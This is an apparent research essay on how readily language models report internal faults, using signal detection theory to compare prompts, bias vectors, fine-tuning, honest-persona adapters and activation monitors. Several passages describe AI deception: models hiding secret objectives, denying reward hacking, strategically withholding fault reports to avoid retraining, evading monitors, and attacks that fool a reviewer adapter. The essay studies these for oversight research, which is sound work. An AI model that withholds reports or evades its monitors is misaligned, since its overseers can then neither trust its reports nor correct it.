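A readier threshold makes most sense when reports take little effort to check. In breast cancer diagnosis, a less invasive biopsy made false alarms less harmful, and Swets and colleagues think doctors may have adopted a more lenient threshold as a result. A second check on a model's reports could have the same effect. For example, a check that confirmed 80% of real anomalies and mistakenly confirmed 1% of false alarms would leave about 51 real anomalies and 73 false alarms from the readier setting's reports.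 The cautious setting alone gives 11 real anomalies and 120 false alarms, so the two-step procedure would catch more anomalies with fewer false alarms.

This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Asking the same model the same question again probably wouldn't qualify, but reading its activations with a probe or rerunning the task might. Two checks can also be too few when the condition is rare. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that, in a company where 0.3% of employees had HIV, six out of seven who tested positive on both a screening test and a confirmatory test did not have it.

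### One answer for several readers

When a model answers only yes or no, everyone has to use its threshold. A threshold high enough to spare users thousands of false alarms also hides most of the weak signals that developers could easily have checked, and lowering it for developers brings those false alarms back. When the answer is no, a reader can't tell whether the evidence was absent or just below the threshold.

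A graded answer avoids this, because each reader can choose a cut-off without changing the model. On a five-step confidence scale like the one Landy describes, a user might see only reports at the highest step, while an automatic check could follow up on every report above the lowest.

One reader can also use several cut-offs at once. A radiologist might order more imaging for a moderate probability of cancer and a biopsy for a higher one. Swets and colleagues describe law schools that normally admit applicants above one predicted grade, reject those below another, and look closely at those in between. A developer could ignore the lowest scores, send the middle ones to an automatic check, and give only the highest to an engineer.

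This works only if the grades are informative, as Qwen2.5-7B's confidence was in Ferrara's experiment. If a model reports 100% confidence on most questions, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, readers have very little choice of cut-off.

#### A separate channel for reports

Developers could also assign the reporting to a role other than the assistant. The assistant has learned to be helpful, harmless and agreeable as well as accurate, and these aims can affect its threshold. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B an "observer" role, trained only to answer questions about the assistant accurately. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can use the computation behind the assistant's answers. The observer's answers don't enter the assistant's conversation, so a developer can question it without the user seeing the exchange.

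The researchers tested the observer on problems such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. They scored it by the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, which gives a continuous scale. Its average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.776 when they asked the ordinary assistant the same questions. If the scores for cases with and without a problem followed bell curves of equal width, a reader who tolerated 1% false alarms would catch about 32% of problems with the observer and about 10% with the assistant. Under that assumption, the observer is more sensitive and would catch more problems at any given false-alarm rate.

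Most of the gain came from the training rather than the separate role. The assistant itself reached 0.877 when the researchers gave it similar training. The separate role is still useful in practice because it lets developers change how reports reach each reader without changing how the assistant talks to users.

The form of the score also seems to matter. After further training, the observer could reason before stating a percentage, but this gave an AUROC of only 0.823. The researchers suspect that a single stated number is too coarse, though the reasoning and the extra training could also have contributed. If the model's underlying probabilities are available, they are probably a better basis for choosing a cut-off than a percentage in the text.

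These tests all concerned behaviour, not disturbances inside the network. The observer might have learned to predict what the assistant does without being able to report its internal states. The researchers suggest testing this by manipulating those states directly. Larger models that learned from the same data but didn't share the assistant's weights scored only 0.684 and 0.647, so access to the assistant's own computation probably helps.

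### From injected concepts to real faults

Blood tests for HIV show what can go wrong when a threshold moves to a new setting. Manufacturers chose the thresholds when the tests screened donated blood, where a false alarm wasted a pint of blood. They kept the same thresholds when doctors began to test people, for whom a false alarm could be devastating. The thresholds also stayed the same across groups with infection rates from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. Swets and colleagues calculate that, with the consequences of each outcome held constant, the best value of $\beta$ would fall from about 3,000 at the lowest rate to nearly 1 at the highest.

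Injection experiments carry a similar risk, because the standard prompt tells the model to expect an injection half the time. Real faults are presumably much rarer, but nobody knows how rare. At a base rate of one half, $\beta$ depends only on how harmful each kind of error is. If those harms stay the same, lowering the base rate to 0.1% makes $\beta$ 999 times as high.

Real faults may also produce weaker evidence than a strong injected vector. Suppose they give a $d'$ of 0.9, half the value in the worked example, with everything else unchanged. The false-alarm rates would stay the same, because they depend only on episodes without a fault. But the hit rate would fall from 63.8% to 29% in the readier setting and from 10.8% to under 2% in the cautious one. The readier setting would then be worthwhile only if one miss did more harm than about 260 false alarms, roughly twice as many as before.

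The false-alarm rate may not carry over to routine checks either. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also tested a prompt that didn't mention injections and asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, which is closer to what a routine check would ask. In both Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, false alarms rose and hits fell compared with the standard prompt. Since the two rates moved in opposite directions, the models seem to have become worse at telling trials with an injection from trials without one.

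By contrast, neither model raised false alarms when told that only 20% of trials contained an injection and asked to answer conservatively. Both still detected a moderate share of injections. Developers can therefore state a low base rate in the prompt without stopping the model from reporting injections, at least strong ones.

The disturbances also differ. Rubin and colleagues caution that adding vectors while a model reads short lists of sentences is unlike what happens in normal use. Scaling each vector to the size of the model's activations does not ensure that it disrupts every model equally. A correct answer about an injection may also rely on a crude trace of the kind present even in an untrained network, and a real fault might not leave such a trace.

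The best evidence would come from faults that arise in ordinary use, or at least from realistic faults that researchers plant without adding a vector. Ferrara recommends checking a model's reports against an internal reference, such as a probe. To estimate how many faults go unreported, a developer could investigate a random sample of episodes in which the model reported nothing. In the worked example, 1,000 such episodes from the cautious setting would contain only about one missed anomaly, so a reliable estimate would require a very large sample.

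### When a model withholds reports on purpose

The calculation so far assumes that a model reports whenever its evidence exceeds a threshold. A model that withheld reports strategically would also consider the consequences of reporting. It might report a harmless glitch but deny a fault that would lead a developer to retrain it. A developer who measured its hit rate on harmless glitches would then overestimate how often it reports the faults that matter most.

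Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because the evidence was never too weak. Such a model would also answer no whether or not it had a serious fault, so a reader would learn almost nothing from that answer. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical account of the wider problem, describing every agent by the differences it can perceive. A model that perceives more than its evaluator does can treat inputs it distinguishes as if they were the same, and so answer exactly as a less perceptive model would. A less perceptive model can't imitate a more perceptive one, because it has to give the same answer to inputs it can't tell apart.

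A behavioural test can therefore expose a model that claims an ability it lacks, but not one that hides an ability perfectly, so a strategic model's reports about itself add nothing to what tests already show. Pressing the model harder doesn't help, but letting the evaluator observe more can. Mahran's proof is about perfect imitation and leaves open whether a real model could compute it, so a real model might well make mistakes that give it away.

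Developers can also use sources of information that the model doesn't control. If a model can manipulate its written answers but not a probe's readings, it can hide only states that the probe can't distinguish from innocent ones, provided someone compares the answers with the readings. Adding another monitor helps only if it detects a difference that the existing ones miss.

Some evidence suggests that current models' denials are not mainly strategic. *Strangers to Themselves* used a list experiment, a survey technique in which respondents say only how many statements on a list are true of them, so that no answer admits to a particular one. Where direct questions had failed to reveal harmful behaviour, this technique failed too. If the models had known about their behaviour and merely avoided admitting it, the technique should have revealed some of it, though a model trying to hide its behaviour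 could also give a false count.

Training could make strategic withholding more likely. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. The two roles share weights, and training the observer changed the assistant's behaviour, so bad behaviour the assistant learns might also carry over to the observer. To keep the observer useful for detecting faults, developers therefore have to avoid rewarding the assistant when the observer reports none.

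## Ways to change how readily models report

Removing the refusal direction makes Gemma3-27B report many more injections, but the modified model also answers harmful requests, so a developer couldn't release it. Researchers have looked for less destructive ways to get more reports, such as rewording the question, adding a fixed vector to the network, or training the model to detect injections or to report honestly on itself. They can also read the activations directly instead of asking the model. Most of these methods catch more real cases, some by lowering the threshold for reporting and others by improving detection, but several also disturb unrelated behaviour.

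### Rewording the question

The easiest thing to change is the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compared seven versions of the injection question in Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, using the same injections each time.

| Prompt | What it adds or changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Says that half the trials contain an injection | Moderate hits, no false alarms |
| Free topic | Lets the model discuss any concept if it detects nothing | Moderate hits, no false alarms |
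| Sceptical | Says that only 20% of trials contain an injection and asks for caution | Moderate hits, no false alarms |
| Penalty | Rewards detection but penalizes naming any concept | Moderate hits, no false alarms |
| Fixed format | Demands a rigid yes-or-no layout | Far fewer hits in Gemma, but not in Qwen |
| Hints | Describes injections as "strong associations" | Fewer hits, more false alarms |
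| No explanation | Asks only whether the model notices anything unusual | Fewer hits, more false alarms |

An injection makes a model more likely to mention the concept, so the model might say yes just because that is the easiest way to bring it up. The free-topic and penalty prompts test this. The free-topic prompt lets the model mention the concept after a no, and the penalty prompt removes the benefit of mentioning it after a yes. Hits stayed moderate under both, so the yes answers don't seem to be just a way to mention the concept. Lindsey used a free-topic prompt on Opus 4.1 for the same reason and got almost the same success rate as with the standard prompt.

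The prompt with hints, like the one with no explanation, made the models worse at telling injected trials from control trials, so it did more than lower the threshold for reporting. Vague descriptions of what an injection is like may give a model more ways to mistake ordinary processing for an injection.

Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 an open question, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment. The model answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. These rates give a $d'$ of about 0.6 and a $c$ of about 0.5. If each rate comes from 50 trials, the 95% interval for $d'$ is roughly 0.1 to 1.2. With the standard prompt, the same model had a $d'$ of about 1.8 and a $c$ of about 1.7. The open question got many more yes answers than the standard prompt, but each one was much weaker evidence of an injection.

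Only two of the 50 answers under injection seemed to be based on the injected concept. With "amphitheaters" injected, the model described concert halls inside its processing, and with "memories" it described different textures of remembering. It gave about 19 other yes answers, and would probably have given about ten yes answers with no injection. A developer who used this question for routine checks would have to follow up many reports that gave no clue to what was wrong.

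A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and a developer can remove it at any time. But its effect is hard to predict. The document that made Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's answers much more informative mostly made Llama-3.3-70B answer yes to everything, so developers need to run control trials for each prompt on each model.

### Adding a fixed vector

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also trained a bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the output of one MLP on every trial, with or without an injected concept. The researchers trained it on 8,000 examples, half of them with an injection, covering 400 concepts. The target response was a short sentence that either reported an injected thought and named the word, or denied that there was one. They then tested the vector on 100 concepts not used in training.

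The best vector, in layer 29 of Gemma3-27B, raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of detecting and correctly naming a concept by 54.7 points. False alarms stayed at zero. The paper says the vector "lowers the threshold for accurate self-report", but also describes its main effect as a more assertive style of reporting. We can use the numbers to roughly test whether a lower threshold alone could explain these gains.

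A gain of 74.7 points means the hit rate with the vector was at least 74.7%. In the copy of Gemma3-27B without refusal, $d'$ was about 1.81. At that sensitivity, a threshold low enough for a 74.7% hit rate would produce false alarms on about 13% of control trials, but the researchers saw none. If the true false-alarm rate was 1% or less, $d'$ with the vector was at least 3.0. So either the vector improved sensitivity, or the original model already had a $d'$ of 3.0 or more and a very high threshold. The second possibility is hard to exclude because the 1.81 figure comes from fairly weak injections, and the vector's test may have used stronger ones.

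A fixed vector could improve sensitivity even though it is identical on every trial and so carries no information about the injection. Many features in later layers stay at zero until their input passes some level, and below that level a little extra evidence changes nothing. The fixed vector can raise a feature's input to that level, so that a little evidence does change its output. The activations would contain no more information about the injection than before, but more of it would affect the answer.

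The network's internal activity is compatible with this. With the vector in place, the top gate behind Gemma's default "no" was less active, and features in layers 58 to 61 contributed more to the answer. The vector also contains a general push towards "yes", most visible in layers 33 to 36. Such a push would normally produce false alarms, so the training must have balanced it against the correct answer of "no" on control trials.

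#### What the vector disturbs

The researchers found that a model that reported more injections mostly became less open or accurate about itself in other ways.

| Test of Gemma3-27B | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a hint that changed its answer (general knowledge) | 37.5% | 21.5% |
| Mentions a hint that changed its answer (graduate-level science) | 44.6% | 19.4% |
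| Disowns text that someone else wrote in its name | 36.3% | 16.1% |
| Disowns text that it wrote itself | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| Fully complies with jailbreak prompts | 40.2% | 42.6% |
| Judges correctly whether a summary contains invented content | 70.9% | 67.9% |

The third and fourth rows are the hit rate and false-alarm rate for recognising foreign text. From these rates, $d'$ fell from 1.2 to 0.9 and $c$ rose from 1.0 to 1.4. The same vector therefore made Gemma more likely to report an injection but less likely to deny writing an answer. A generally lower threshold for unusual self-reports would have made both reports more common. A tendency to affirm things fits better, because claiming to have written a text is also an affirmation.

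The researchers blame the short, firm sentences in the training data. With the vector, answers in the hint and foreign-text tests were about half as long, and a model that skips its intermediate reasoning has fewer chances to mention a hint. Longer training answers might avoid the problem. A developer couldn't have found the problem by measuring only hits and false alarms on injections.

### Training a model to detect injections

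Fine-tuning can change more of the network than one vector can. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) used adapters to train seven chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report and name injected concepts. They injected 500 concepts at various strengths. The training data also included clean trials, trials with random noise, and trials where the prompt suggested the wrong concept. Half of the examples were ordinary instructions, to preserve the models' general abilities.

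On 121 new concepts, Qwen2.5-32B's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and it named the concept correctly on 71.2% of trials. Llama 3 8B only reached 43.3%. No model raised a false alarm on the main test's 125 clean trials, though the true rate could still be about 2%. But Gemma 2 9B raised false alarms on 4 to 6% of trials when Fonseca Rivera and Africa varied which word in the prompt received the injection. When they trained it on injections a quarter of the way up the network, it reported an injection on every trial.

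#### A narrow detector

If a model has a lower threshold for a general sense that something is wrong, it should report any disturbance of similar size. To test this, Fonseca Rivera and Africa calculated concept vectors by other methods and scaled them to the same length. The trained Gemma 2 9B detected 89 to 96% of vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as those from training (cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more). It detected 64% of vectors from a method with a similarity of 0.70, and between 1% and 9% from three methods with similarities below 0.3.

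This is partly because the training taught the models to answer no to random noise. That makes sense if the aim is to detect steering with meaningful concepts, but noise in the activations is also a real disturbance, and a model trained this way learns to deny it. This matters to a developer who wants to hear about unexpected faults, because a real fault may look more like the noise than like the vector for "London". The pain study found similarly poor transfer from the states used in training to new ones.

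The mechanism also looks more like a new way of reaching the answer than a lower threshold. In the trained Gemma, injections of different concepts start in different directions and gradually turn towards a shared one over the following layers. Their average cosine similarity with that shared direction rises from about 0.2 at the injected layer to 0.75 at the last. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used a simple linear formula to predict the final change for each concept, then added that change at the last layer. The probability of a report was 0.503, almost the same as with a full injection (0.502). Adding the original vector at the last layer gave a probability of only 0.326.

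The original Gemma already transforms injected vectors in a similarly predictable way, but the result doesn't trigger a report even in the trained model. Training therefore seems to have redirected an existing process so that its output could lead the model to answer yes. This would make the model's answers more sensitive without much new detection in the earlier layers.

#### The cost in refusal and ability

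After the training, Qwen2.5-32B complied with 23% of a set of 100 harmful requests without any injection, up from 1%. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa added a vector that promotes compliance, the trained model complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every injection strength. Detecting a disturbance did not help the models resist it. In five models, vectors that promote a specific wrong answer to a factual question succeeded 4 to 25 points more often after the training.

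General ability also declined, most in Gemma 2 9B. A developer can reduce this decline by applying the adapter at less than full strength, but this also lowers detection.

| Adapter strength | Injections detected | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 58.0% | 33.2% |
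| 1.0 | 95% | 51.1% | 13.0% |

The loss of refusal matters most to a developer who wants reports from a model in everyday use, because a model that answers nearly a quarter of harmful requests isn't fit for release. More harmlessness training could restore refusals, but if the raised-threshold hypothesis is right, it could also suppress the new reports again. The developer would have to measure refusals, hits and false alarms together after every round of training. Using the adapter only on a private research copy avoids the risk to users, but the reports would describe that copy, which may not have the same faults as the released model.

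Weaker refusal may also partly explain why the models report more, since removing refusal had this effect in Gemma3-27B. It is unlikely to be the main reason, because Qwen still refused most harmful requests while reporting nearly every injection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa point out that even light fine-tuning on harmless data can erode refusal, so the loss may be a general side effect of retraining. Results with the bias vector support this reading and show that reporting can increase with little change in refusal. The vector greatly raised hits in Gemma3-27B, while the refusal rate on jailbreak prompts fell only from 10.0% to 9.4%.

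A model that reliably detects injections also creates a problem for auditors, who use injections to test models. For example, they steer a model to suppress its awareness of being tested and then watch what it does. If the model can tell that someone is steering it, it might behave differently.

### Training honest reports

Injections have a known cause but rarely matter in themselves. Other researchers have trained models to report things that concern auditors more directly, such as hidden objectives or rules the models have broken. The model's text often already contains this information, but the model may not disclose it.

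#### Admitting mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them the model answers a factual question correctly, and in the other half it answers wrongly. It then says truthfully whether its answer was right. Supervised fine-tuning had failed to make Olmo's reports of injections informative.

They then gave the model long tasks with a secret second objective, such as getting a user's email address, and told it to keep this confidential. When asked afterwards about hidden objectives, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to one. The fine-tuned model had an F1 score of 0.98, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true. With a false-alarm rate of 0 to 1%, this means it admitted about 96 or 97% of its hidden objectives. Further questions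 recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

The objective was in the model's instructions, so the original model almost certainly had the information and withheld it. Training made the model more willing to report the objective rather than better at detecting it. This isn't quite the same as lowering the amount of evidence the model needs before it reports, because the evidence was already strong. The fine-tuned model was more honest about its secret objectives but still carried them out as successfully as before.

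How often the model admitted something depended on the wording of the question. It did well when asked about hidden objectives and worst when asked whether its behaviour was harmful. Some of the objectives weren't obviously harmful, such as booking flights on an expensive airline, which explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues also suspect that training from human feedback makes models especially reluctant to call themselves "harmful" or "unsafe". If they are right, harmlessness training suppresses some admissions because models avoid applying those words to themselves, and an auditor would get better answers with neutral wording.

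Half of the training answers are wrong, and this has the serious side effect of making models answer more factual questions incorrectly. Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, tested models on factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. A model trained with the original recipe got 43% of them wrong, and one trained on a new set of invented errors got 48% wrong. A model trained on mistakes that GPT-4.1 really makes got 11% wrong, close to the 9% that the untrained model got wrong when asked again.

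This gentler version, which trained the model on its own errors, did not make it much more honest in new situations. In one test, the prompt included instructions to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on invented errors confessed to wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than to right ones. For the model trained on its own errors, the difference was 5 points, about the same as without training. The gap between the two models was also large for hidden objectives.

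Chaurasia and colleagues could not find the reason. They suspected that a model learns nothing from confessing its own mistakes because it believes them, but training on weakly held mistakes worked no better than training on strongly held ones. For now, the version that works is useful only on a copy of the model made for auditing.

#### Keeping the reward or the weights apart

OpenAI's confessions method (Joglekar and colleagues, December 2025) trains a model to report its faults without training it to make errors. After its main answer, the model writes a confession about whether it followed its instructions, and a second model rewards the confession for honesty. This reward is separate from the reward for the answer, so the model gains nothing by hiding a fault in its confession. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained models missed few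 cases of misbehaviour.

The improvement from training was modest, because the model already confessed fairly well without it. On some tests, the trained model also confessed slightly more often to things it hadn't done, which a lower threshold would explain. The OpenAI researchers found no deliberate omissions in its confessions before or after training, so most of the gain probably came from more thorough confessions rather than more honest ones. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic similarly marked off a section of the answer and trained the model only to be honest there. This worked no better than training the assistant itself to be more honest and then asking it to answer in that section.

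Confessions still come from the same weights as the main answer, so training one can change the other. Dietz and colleagues avoid this by putting an "honest persona" into an adapter that stays off until the model has answered. They then switch it on and have the model mark the answer as a pass or a fail. Training the adapter can't affect the main answer, so a developer could make the reviewer flag answers as readily as necessary without weakening refusal or accuracy for users. The observer role trained into Qwen3.6-27B lacks this advantage because it shares its weights with the assistant.

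They tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward model, such as favouring population figures in brackets, and to deny doing so. Half of its test answers exploited these biases. The table gives the results, with $d'$ and $c$ calculated from the published rates.

| Reviewer | Faulty answers caught | Clean answers flagged | d′ | c |
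|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, untrained | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 1.7% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Adapter, active while rereading the conversation | 96.6% | 4.7% | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| Adapter, active only for the review | 78.0% | 8.5% | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| The same, trained on the altered model's own answers | 96.6% | 22.0% | 2.6 | −0.5 |

The best adapter had a lower threshold and higher sensitivity than the ordinary Llama, which could judge only the visible text. The untrained model never flagged anything, so its sensitivity is unknown. The adapter's written reviews often named the invented preference behind an answer, which no outside reader could have known. The adapter's reported rates are slightly inflated because Dietz and colleagues report the best result from two to four wordings of the review request.

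The third and fourth rows suggest that the adapter probably doesn't work by inspecting the states that produced the answer. When it is active for the whole conversation, it recomputes those states with altered weights. When it is active only for the review, it can use the original states, which should help if its accuracy comes from introspection, but $d'$ fell from 3.5 to 2.1. The adapter may mainly reread the text and compare it with what the model has learned about its own habits. That self-knowledge is useful, but it wouldn't reveal a disturbance that doesn't affect the text.

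Adapters trained on some kinds of misbehaviour usually worked on others, but they were very bad at spotting made-up statistics unless they had been trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model internally represents that it is flattering a user but may not represent that a number is invented. Making a model readier to report a fault doesn't help if the network carries no usable sign of it. The adapter can also be manipulated. An automated attacker that targeted it directly usually got it to pass a harmful answer within about four attempts, although adding a short note about jailbreaks to the review request protected Qwen3-32B through 50 attempts.

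### Reading the activations directly

Developers can also detect unusual internal states without relying on the model's answers. They can use a probe to compute a score from the model's activations and decide which scores count as an alarm. Trained denial and refusal then don't affect the threshold.

Sensitivity now depends on the probe, which has its own limits. Dietz and colleagues compared linear probes with their honest persona on nine kinds of misbehaviour in Qwen3-14B. On kinds that both had trained on, the probes were right 88.2% of the time and the persona 93.9%. On new kinds, the probes dropped to 81.0% and the persona to 90.6%. A probe also detects only what its designer trained it to detect, and its score doesn't show what is wrong.

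Newer tools turn activations into text, so an auditor doesn't have to know in advance what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, the kind of state that self-reports miss.

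The reward discourages withholding, because anything missing from the description makes the activation harder to rebuild. But the reward doesn't directly depend on whether the description is true, and a faint disturbance changes the activation so little that leaving it out would barely lower the reward. The copy that writes the descriptions also starts with the original model's weights, so it could inherit some of that model's tendencies. Researchers could measure these effects with concept injection, by counting how often the descriptions mention an injected concept at each strength and how often they mention one that nobody injected.

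Other tools read out the concepts in a model's middle layers. The Jacobian lens does this by averaging estimates of how small changes in a middle layer affect later ones. In preliminary work, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards the noisiest estimates and more reliably finds the intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning. A better lens could also show how much of the fading in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's last few layers comes from the logit lens rather than from the model itself.

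Anthropic now relies on such methods more than it used to. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted towards work that helps with safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Developers therefore still have reason to ask a model about its internal states, and to investigate when its answer conflicts with what the tools find in its activations.
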